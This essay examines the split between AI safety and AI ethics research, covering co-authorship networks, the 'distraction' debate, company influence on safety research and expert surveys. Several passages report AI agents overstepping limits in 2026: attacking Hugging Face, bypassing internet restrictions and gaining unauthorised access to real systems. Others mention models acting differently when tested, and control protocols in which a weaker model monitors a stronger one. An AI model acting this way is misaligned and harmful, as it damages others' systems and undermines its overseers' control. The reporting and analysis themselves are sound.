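Their main measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Here, two people are linked if they have written a paper together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work mostly on safety, while Dev, Elif and Farid work mostly on ethics. Ana, Ben and Chloe have all written with one another, which makes three links. Elif has written with Dev and with Farid, which makes two more. The only link between the groups is a paper by Chloe and Dev. Five of the six links join members of the same group, so homophily is 83%. If the six had chosen co-authors without regard to field,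 we would expect about 40%, because only six of the fifteen possible pairs belong to the same group.

Roytburg and Miller found almost the same figure, 83.1%, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

They also looked for people like Chloe and Dev, who lie on every route from Ana to Farid. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. The paper's abstract attributes these bridging links to 5% of *papers*, but Roytburg and Miller measured authors. Busy authors lie on most routes through any such network, so the high figure alone doesn't show that the connection between safety and ethics is unusually fragile. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and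 ethics labels at random, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the routes. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the way researchers co-author papers in general.

Their figures on distance are also less clear than the headline finding suggests. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher connect within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs of two ethics researchers connect within five steps. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be that close to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another randomly chosen ethics researcher, which suggests that AI ethics is scattered as well as separate from AI safety.

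A more serious problem is that the 83.1% doesn't fit Roytburg and Miller's description of it as links between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Under their labels, authors with keywords from both lists count as mixed, as did 51% of authors with at least two papers. Nobody who counts as purely safety can therefore have written with somebody who counts as purely ethics, so homophily among pure authors would have to be 100%. Chloe and Dev's joint paper, for example, must contain keywords from at least one list. If it has safety keywords, Dev no longer counts as purely ethics, and if it has ethics keywords, Chloe no longer counts as purely safety.

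The published figure must therefore involve mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each of them to either safety or ethics, because the three percentages then fit together exactly. For every link between the groups, 73.5% implies 2.77 links within safety, and 68.2% implies 2.14 within ethics. Together, that makes 4.91 out of 5.91 links within the groups, or 83.1%. If so, many of the people counted in the evidence for two separate camps have written about both subjects.

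The labels may also make co-authors look more alike than they are. A paper's keywords count towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so two people with two papers each, one of them joint, share about half the evidence for their labels. They will often get the same label even if their separate work differs. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the connection between joint papers and labels. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only papers they didn't write together, and would probably give a lower figure.

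Roytburg and Miller may also have made the communities look closer than they are by leaving out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears, and journals, where many ethicists publish. People who publish only in those places probably have fewer ties to the other side. The study can't show who reads whom. A safety researcher may know the literature on fairness well without ever having written a paper with an ethicist, and reading probably matters more than co-authorship for explaining disagreement. Roytburg and Miller also didn't compare safety and ethics with other specialisms, such as vision and translation, whose members may be just as reluctant to write papers with people outside their own specialism.

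Even a perfect measure of this separation wouldn't show how far apart the people studying long-term risk and present harms are, because the safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "AI robustness" as well as "existential risk". A paper on helping a car's camera cope with fog could count as safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and found that much of the work addressed practical problems in current systems, such as robustness to unexpected inputs. They warn that if people equate AI safety with existential risk, researchers who care about safety but doubt existential risk may stay away.

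Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared 1,780 safety papers with the 1,770 ethics papers from AIES and FAccT, and found that both fields study misuse, unreliable benchmarks and ways to explain a model's decisions. Ethicists mostly want these explanations so they can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them so they can prevent the failure. Ethicists also often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. The safety papers have become more similar to the ethics papers over the years, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that part of this may come from AI writing tools making everyone's prose sound alike.

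Researchers can evidently work on the same problem without writing papers together. This separation can't explain why safety researchers disagree with each other. Whether it affects researchers' estimates of existential risk is unknown, because neither study collected any.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many ethicists' stronger complaint about AI safety is that talk of extinction takes attention, money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness must wait until somebody has dealt with a catastrophe that may never come. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned against letting exaggerated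 fears about human survival distract policymakers, although the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason for some people to work on extinction, but it doesn't show that their work has no downside for others. Whether that work is a distraction is a separate question from whether the danger is real.

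Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. Participants overall worried much more about present harms than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to search the data afterwards for a convenient result.

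*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the claim that concern about long-term risks distracts from present harms "simply is not true". Hoes concludes more cautiously, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified because people can worry about several risks at once, while money and working time are limited. A survey participant can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but if a ministry has ten AI officials and four spend the year preparing for a loss of control, only six remain to deal with hiring software. An experiment on newspaper readers would not measure this trade-off. Reading a few headlines is also very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of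 Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

Whether money has moved from one cause to the other depends on where it would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving's recruitment team belongs to the half of the organisation that works on global catastrophes. If AI didn't exist, the team's budget might well go to preventing pandemics rather than to research on fairness. The two communities more plausibly compete for government money and for young computer scientists, whom both want to recruit.

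The conference count could partly test this complaint, since it has a separate class for ethics and fairness papers. If their share fell while the share of safety papers rose, that would fit the complaint. It would still be weak evidence, because the three conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the share of ethics papers could fall even as their number grew.

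### The dispute over "near-term" and "long-term"

In an early attempt to end the quarrel, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the problems are connected. For example, the problem of holding companies accountable arises with both simple and very capable systems.

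In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions. A researcher who calls a problem "long-term" may mean that it involves very capable AI, that its effects will come late or last a long time, that it is uncertain, or that it is extreme. But a fraud detector can use simple technology and still seriously harm a family for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to state which of these meanings they intended, so that people could see where they really disagreed, including about priorities.

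Their advice seems to have had little effect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) crossed the boundary by examining how present systems could add to existential risks from other sources. But many writers kept the division and renamed it "safety" and "ethics", or "existential risk" and "present harms". Prunkl later co-wrote *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) with Swoboda and others. It assesses the complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms, a complaint that makes sense only if one can tell the two kinds of concern apart.

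In 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still listed it as an open question whether a single framework could treat biased algorithms and a future loss of control as different degrees of the same loss of human agency. The labels "safety" and "ethics" are hard to avoid even in their own method. They classify everything in the AIES proceedings as ethics, although Prunkl and Whittlestone published their argument against dividing the field there. A newer organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, tries to bring the communities together, but Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

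## Do products and company money decide which safety problems get studied?

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics compete for the same young computer scientists, but companies hire most of them. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, according to MIT Sloan's summary of a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They also found that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes the companies' lead to better access to data, computing power and skilled people.

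*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, the companies wrote about 30% of these papers but received 60% of the citations.

Companies have clearly become powerful in AI research, but that doesn't show they decide what researchers study, because a company may hire people for work they already wanted to do. Whether companies do decide matters for the disagreement about existential risk. If AI products and services in use now or about to be released draw researchers towards some safety problems and away from others, experts will have plenty of evidence about some dangers and mostly arguments about the rest.

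### How a company could change what researchers study

Salaries are the most obvious influence. A safety researcher who joins a company may spend more time on problems its customers notice. To show this, someone would have to compare researchers who moved to companies with similar researchers who stayed at universities, over time. Suppose 40% of both groups' papers were about long-term risk beforehand. If the share fell to 20% among those who moved and 35% among those who stayed, the move would probably explain about 15 points of the first group's 20-point drop. The PhD figures can't show this effect, because they record where people went, not what they would have studied elsewhere.

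Computing power matters most for experiments on the largest models. Ahmed told the Financial Times, in a story reposted on Slashdot as *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, that many researchers he and his co-authors spoke to had given up certain lines of research because they felt they couldn't compete with industry. These researchers were giving their own reasons, but people can be wrong about why they changed topic, and Ahmed doesn't mention how many of them worked on safety. A lottery for time on public computers would provide better evidence. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so a large difference in their later topics would have to come from the computing power.

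Companies also control the records of what people ask their chatbots and how the chatbots fail. Strauss and colleagues argue that outsiders rarely get to see these records. A university researcher can test whether a model gives biased answers, but can't easily find out whether months of conversation with it make lonely people lonelier. So limited access could hold back research on present harms as well as long-term risk.

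Grants from companies might steer academics in the same way. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that company papers receive significantly more citations than academic ones and that companies set research trends ahead of universities. We would expect this if academics chose topics to attract company funding, but also if companies employed good researchers who recognised promising topics early. The paper also reports that authors don't disclose conflicts of interest sufficiently, which makes the effect of grants hard to study. The best test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one.

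A company can also let its staff study a problem and then stop them from publishing the results. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) cite Google's opposition to a paper on the dangers of large language models, a dispute that led to Timnit Gebru's departure. They take this as a sign that companies have strong incentives to play down the weaknesses of their technology. A single case can't show how often companies interfere with research.

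Strauss and colleagues found that the number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The company may be holding papers back from competitors, but it has also moved from pure research towards building its Gemini products, so its staff may be writing fewer papers. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need a list of every study the company finished, including unpublished ones. A company can also have good reasons to withhold a paper, since research on how to defeat a safeguard may help attackers.

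Finally, product failures could influence what researchers study without anyone paying them to study it. If so, the number of papers on a problem should grow faster after a well-known failure than the number on similar problems that caused no scandal. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. Yet none of the 22 papers they found on AI's influence on behaviour was about addiction or relationships with chatbots. The lawsuits were still fairly new when the count of papers ended, so the research may have come later.

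### Do companies make the field narrower?

Klinger and colleagues searched 1.84 million preprints, posted up to August 2020, for papers on AI. They used a program to group words that tend to appear together into topics, then described each paper as a mixture of those topics. By their main measures, research is diverse if it is spread evenly over many topics, especially topics that rarely occur in the same paper.

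The diversity of AI research grew strongly after 2012 and stagnated from about 2017. Companies took part in about a tenth of the work, but their papers covered a narrower range of topics than the rest and received about twice as many citations. They wrote relatively often about advertising and recommender systems and relatively little about health, ethics and law, but they also wrote more than universities about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. So commercial interest can apparently increase research on one safety problem while others get less attention.

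The evidence that companies do narrower research is weaker when Klinger and colleagues compare individual organisations of similar output. Companies had the narrower research profile in eight of nine basic versions of this comparison, but the gap was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only two. Some leading universities were also among the narrowest organisations, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Companies may have influenced these universities, which often collaborate with them. Another possible explanation is that ambitious researchers everywhere choose the methods that work best at the time. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is descriptive and doesn't show that companies caused the narrowing.

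In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers justified their work in the 100 most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the values they expressed. Performance came up in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% explained how the project served a need of society, and 68% didn't mention such a need. One paper discussed possible negative consequences and another briefly mentioned them.

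Over the same decade, the share of these papers with at least one company author rose from 24% to 55%. Birhane and colleagues show only that the two findings occur together, not that one caused the other. Universities had ties to 81% of the later papers, slightly more than companies did. The history of benchmarks also shows that the habit of judging research by measured performance began with government money, before the internet companies became important. A stronger test would compare company and university papers on the same subject. It would also need to include less famous papers, because the most cited ones are those that other researchers found most useful.

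The lack of discussion of harm in these papers still helps explain how people became experts on machine learning without studying its dangers. But the papers are too old to describe the training of people who entered the field after ChatGPT.

### What companies publish about safety

Strauss and colleagues used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a category that included ethics and bias, from 9,439 papers on generative AI. Most of the companies' influential safety work concerned alignment and testing, usually before a model's release. University researchers paid much more attention to ethics and bias.

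Strauss and colleagues report in a footnote that about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. It's therefore unlikely that companies simply leave published safety research to others. However, the comparison doesn't include unpublished research or money spent, and a company with a huge product budget can devote a large share of its papers to safety but only a small share of its resources.

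Companies and universities may still choose different problems. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where AI products can do serious harm. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched, and the team concludes that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The table gives their counts as matching papers per 1,000 papers on generative AI.

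| Area | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published about twice as often as universities on accuracy, which paying customers care about immediately, and much less often on misinformation, which mostly harms people who aren't customers. Commercial incentives seem to explain this difference. But the two groups hardly differed in half of the areas, even though universities have no chatbot sales to protect. The numbers are also small, with only 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation after adjustment for each institution's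 share of the authors.

The figures for medicine and finance are weak evidence about safety research, because only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety and reliability research. Most of the papers were probably about uses of AI in hospitals and banks. Universities often have medical schools, which would explain part of the gap even if companies were not reluctant to do this research.

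Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and an "x-risk ideology", a preoccupation with unlikely future catastrophes, but they test neither explanation. Commercial incentives should also lead companies to neglect long-term risks that don't affect sales, whereas a preoccupation with catastrophe would mean that work on long-term risk is crowding out research on products. Counting papers on deployed systems can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the count would be low under either.

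*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) comes closer to separating them because it covers only research that could help prevent large-scale accidents and misuse. It identifies 80 such papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorts them into 11 categories.

The largest category, with 31 papers, was about better ways to use human feedback in training. In the standard method, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Researchers originally developed this for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult customers. Another 19 papers were about interpretability, which has a less direct connection to products. The two categories make up more than 60% of the total.

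At the other end, there was one paper on "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so they can study the problem. There were none on risks from interactions between AI systems or on controlling misaligned models. Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. They expected companies to remain reluctant to work on model organisms, interactions between systems and new designs that are safe from the start.

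The pattern fits the incentives fairly well, but it's still a correlation. Delaney and colleagues used their own judgment to assess the incentives. They deliberately left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks. Some topics may also have had few papers because they were new or difficult. Control had only just become a research area, and universities and nonprofits had published hardly anything on it either.

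### Four explanations for the same record

Many safety researchers think pressure to release products crowds out long-term work. The best-known account comes from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

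Leike saw the decisions himself, so his statement is better evidence of a cause than any count of papers. But his statement is about one company, and he had lost an argument over its resources. Delaney and colleagues note that he then announced he would continue research on AI-assisted safety at Anthropic. Product pressure at OpenAI may therefore have moved some long-term research to a competitor instead of ending it. If so, the companies would differ more from one another, and an average over all of them would hide that difference.

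Other researchers think products help by turning vague worries into problems that people can study. For example, millions of users quickly reveal what a model has learned from human feedback and what it has learned badly. Delaney and colleagues expected something similar for power-seeking, a model's tendency to acquire resources or influence that it doesn't need for its task. They predicted that once models showed this behaviour, companies would take more interest in it and experiments would become easier. On this view, products delay some long-term research but later provide the material for it.

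The delay could still be dangerous if, as Steinhardt warns, some failures appear too suddenly to be fixed in time. Which of these two explanations is right therefore depends partly on whether early failures give enough warning, which engineers and theorists dispute.

A more cynical explanation is that companies encourage talk of extreme risk because they profit from it. A product that might end the world sounds impressive, and ambitious people may want to work on it. Companies may also hope for strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Guerrero-Saade's complaint about recruitment and the suspicion that Hubinger's warning was marketing are both versions of this explanation. Delaney and colleagues agree that a good reputation for safety probably attracts talented staff and customers.

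Yet they also describe research that a company with this motive would avoid. A paper that demonstrates deception in a model could alarm customers and encourage regulation. If an accident followed, the paper could also help prove negligence by showing that the company knew about the danger. A company may therefore profit from warnings about AI in general but lose from evidence that its own model is dangerous. If the warnings were mainly a sales pitch, we would expect many public statements and very little such evidence. The single paper on model organisms among the 80 is consistent with that, although it came from Anthropic, the company that critics most often accuse of marketing fear.

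Companies can also gain from playing the danger down. A company that sells chatbots, or the chips that run them, will find more customers and face fewer rules if people aren't worried about AI. Jensen Huang has a commercial reason to dismiss Hinton's estimate, just as Anthropic has a commercial reason to appear unusually responsible. Neither motive shows that a claim is false, and both kinds of company employ people who would probably hold the same views if they had no money at stake.

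Applied researchers might be sceptical even without any pressure from an employer. They often see AI systems invent court cases or fail at simple tasks, and may find it hard to believe that something so unreliable could take over the world. But a lot depends on the kind of failure they see. An engineer who has spent years correcting false citations may think AI is incompetent, while one who investigates break-ins by AI systems at other companies may think it is capable and badly controlled.

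Data on papers can't show whether products and company money influence how dangerous researchers think advanced AI is. Strauss, Delaney, Klinger, Birhane and their colleagues studied what researchers published, not how likely those researchers thought a catastrophe was. Someone can study adversarial examples because an employer pays for it and still expect advanced AI to be either harmless or catastrophic.

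### What the companies did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide in public how much product work to give up for safety. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by reward, meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it again paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

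Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents involving the company's own models. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests because someone had set up an outside company's test environment incorrectly. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. All the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's response included halting outside cyber tests and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks.

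These pauses contradict the simplest crowding-out explanation, that product work always wins. Both companies were racing each other and Google, and every week without training was expensive. The pauses are also hard to explain as mere advertising, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could have published a statement and carried on training.

But a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. Its models had broken into other organisations' computers, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The pauses therefore show that a serious incident can temporarily outweigh a release schedule, but not whether the companies would have stopped for a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, the kind Leike's team was supposed to study.

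The timing supports this caution, because the training stopped after the incidents. If long-term concerns had strongly shaped priorities, the warning signs OpenAI's staff saw in May might have been enough for a pause, provided its leaders had known about them.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to other work, but this may be weaker evidence of a change in priorities than it seems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the company's response and reports that the engineers would focus mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, however, reports that Anthropic had redirected them temporarily during an earlier company-wide security push, and that they also worked on reliability and privacy.

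If eSecurity Planet is right about the order of events, the move can't have been a reaction to the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic may have taken security seriously before it had to. But customers also want a reliable service that keeps their data private, so a purely commercial company could have made the same decision. The move also doesn't show that Anthropic did more research on long-term risk, since product engineers who secure a network are not necessarily studying why models misbehave.

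Better evidence would come from each company publishing, every few months, the share of its computing power and senior staff that goes to safety research, divided by subject. If the share rose after the incidents and stayed high once the safeguards were in place, safety's higher priority would have been more than temporary. If it fell back as soon as training resumed, Leike's complaint would look right for 2026 as well. Outside auditors would have to check the categories, because a company can relabel much of its product work as safety.

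### Do incidents and long-term concerns now lead to the same research?

Products and company money do decide which safety problems get studied in some areas. Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use isolated computers without internet access by default. These organisations must check the isolation before each test, define what the model may do and monitor it continuously. Anthropic has also blocked outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters by default and reduced the number of employees with standing access to the files that contain its models. Fear of a lawsuit next year would justify all these measures, as would fear that a much more capable system will escape.

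Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats the same subjects as preparation for more capable AI. It focuses on four areas: security against theft and sabotage, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and public policy. The first two also help protect today's customers, so the two goals overlap. The roadmap doesn't show which goal drives the spending, because a company has a reason to describe security it needs anyway as preparation for the distant future.

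Research on control has probably become more attractive to companies for this reason. In one method that Delaney and colleagues describe, a highly capable model writes code, and a weaker model that researchers have more reason to trust checks it for hidden ways into the system. People review anything the weaker model flags. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues saw little commercial benefit in control, except that it might let a company use a model it didn't fully trust. After the events of 2026, being able to use such a model is worth a lot of money.

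The incidents also gave companies a good reason to study how their own agents interact. Delaney and colleagues had expected weak incentives to study interactions between AI systems, because it is often unclear whom to blame when systems from different developers cause harm together. But the agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face attack all belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear who was responsible. Companies still have less reason to study how their agents interact with a competitor's.

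The same goes for research on why models misbehave. eSecurity Planet mentions an experiment showing how flawed training incentives can lead to broader misaligned behaviour. It sounds much like the work on model organisms that Delaney and colleagues expected most companies other than Anthropic to avoid. Theorists have wanted to know for years whether teaching a model to cheat on tests also teaches it to cheat elsewhere, and a company that wants its agents to stop cheating on tests needs to know too.

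The incidents do little to help researchers with some long-term problems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages that investigators could read, so engineers can improve their monitoring and see whether it works. But a more capable model might behave well whenever it detected a test. Delaney and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars produced fewer emissions in official tests than on the road. Good test results after a repair would then not show that the repair had worked. The break-ins also don't help people judge plans too complicated for them to understand.

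Research on AI systems designed to be safe from the start may also depend on public money. Researchers in this area want, for example, mathematical proof that a system will stay below a certain level of risk. Such a system would probably be less capable at first, so companies have little reason to sell it while ordinary models keep improving. The British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into this approach. Companies therefore don't fully determine which safety problems get studied, although they spend far more on the methods they already use.

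The overlap also leaves out much of AI ethics. Stronger isolation does not help a patient who gets worse advice because of her race, or a teenager who has become dependent on a chatbot. Companies may work on such problems when customers complain, courts award damages or governments demand it. So far the incidents have done much more to connect long-term safety with computer security, which companies were already willing to pay for, than with research on the people AI products harm.

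## Does knowing more about AI or about safety predict what an expert believes?

The topics of researchers' papers don't show how dangerous they think advanced AI is. But if separate fields and employers explain much of the disagreement, a researcher's training and job should help predict their view. Two surveys allow a rough test. In one, Field asked AI experts how much they knew about safety research. In the other, a much larger survey from 2023, Grace and colleagues compared answers by employer, seniority, region and how much people had already thought about the subject.

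### Who Field asked, and what they knew

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people he emailed had written NeurIPS papers. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, a research programme in AI safety. The fellowship also funded the study, which was one of its summer projects. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from this fellowship, so their views may partly reflect how one programme chooses its fellows.

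Some respondents did not finish the questionnaire. The published breakdown by profession is consistent with a total of 86 people (57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others), close to the 87 who reached the final third.

Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on transcripts of 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk. He then looked for statements whose answers were correlated. Respondents who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off a misbehaving system. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced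 systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

These are clusters of statements, and they don't show that experts divide neatly into two camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a group holds each of two beliefs, a correlation of 0.25 means that nearly four in ten people hold only one of them.

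The 2023 survey also found many researchers with views between the extremes. Grace and colleagues asked roughly 650 researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer fell below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to gain power, which is the trait that matters most to the "agent" view. Researchers disagreed about that trait too, and many chose answers between "very unlikely" and "very likely".

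Field measured knowledge by asking people how familiar they were with four terms from safety research and four from machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Safety research | Unfamiliar | Machine learning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | Logistic regression | 2% |
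| Instrumental convergence | 63% | Markov random fields | 41% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% include people who had heard the term but knew no more. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably a good many more.

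Even the correct figure is a weak measure of ignorance. About four in ten of these experts were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning textbooks, but that doesn't mean they don't understand machine learning. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

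### How much do knowledge and profession explain?

Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. His main evidence is that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one answer that the other accounts for, which here is (−0.23)² = 0.053, or about 5%. If we guessed that every respondent would give the average answer, we would typically be off by 1.19 points on the five-point scale. Adjusting each guess for the person's familiarity with instrumental convergence would reduce that error to about 1.16 points.

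The true share could be higher, because people rate their own knowledge imprecisely and one statement is a crude measure of what someone thinks about risk. If each answer were only 60% reliable, the underlying correlation would be about −0.38, which would account for 15% of the variance. Chance could also have made the observed correlation too strong or too weak. With about 90 respondents, the data are compatible with any correlation from −0.02 to −0.42.

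Profession seems to matter more. Safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. The published averages are consistent with seven safety researchers, 55 academics and 14 people in industry, slightly fewer than the breakdown by profession implies.

1. The average for all 76 people is (7 × 1.57 + 55 × 3.27 + 14 × 3.57) / 76, or 3.17.
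2. The groups differ from this average by −1.60, 0.10 and 0.40 points. Squaring these differences and weighting them by group size gives (7 × 2.56 + 55 × 0.01 + 14 × 0.16) / 76, or 0.27.
3. The standard deviation of all answers was 1.19, so the total variance is 1.19², or 1.42. Profession accounts for 0.27 / 1.42, or about 19%.

Nearly all of the 19% comes from the seven safety researchers. Without them, the difference between academics and people in industry accounts for about 1% of the variance. If Field had happened to reach seven whose average was 2.5, the figure would have been about 5%. The calculation also leaves out respondents with other jobs.

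The estimate that profession accounts for about a fifth of the variance also depends on the share of safety researchers in Field's survey, and a bigger sample would not fix that. They made up about 9% of the 76 respondents. With the same differences of opinion, profession would account for about 40% of the variance if half the respondents worked on safety, and about 4% if only 1% did.

The same calculation for other statements gives smaller shares.

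| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Variance explained by profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 19% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 13% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 9% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 8% |
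| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 5% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 1% |

Field defines AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last row of the table fits poorly with his conclusion. If scepticism came from ignorance of instrumental convergence, we would expect safety researchers to differ most from the others on self-preservation, but they hardly differ at all. The two groups disagree much more about whether people could turn off a system that behaved badly. Many academics apparently expect advanced AI to resist being switched off, or at least to have a motive to, and still trust people to manage it.

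The seven safety researchers may also account for most of the correlation with familiarity. If they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than the others rated theirs, on a scale from 0 to 4, and knowledge made no difference among the rest, a realistic spread of scores would produce a correlation of about −0.19. That is close to the −0.23 that Field found.

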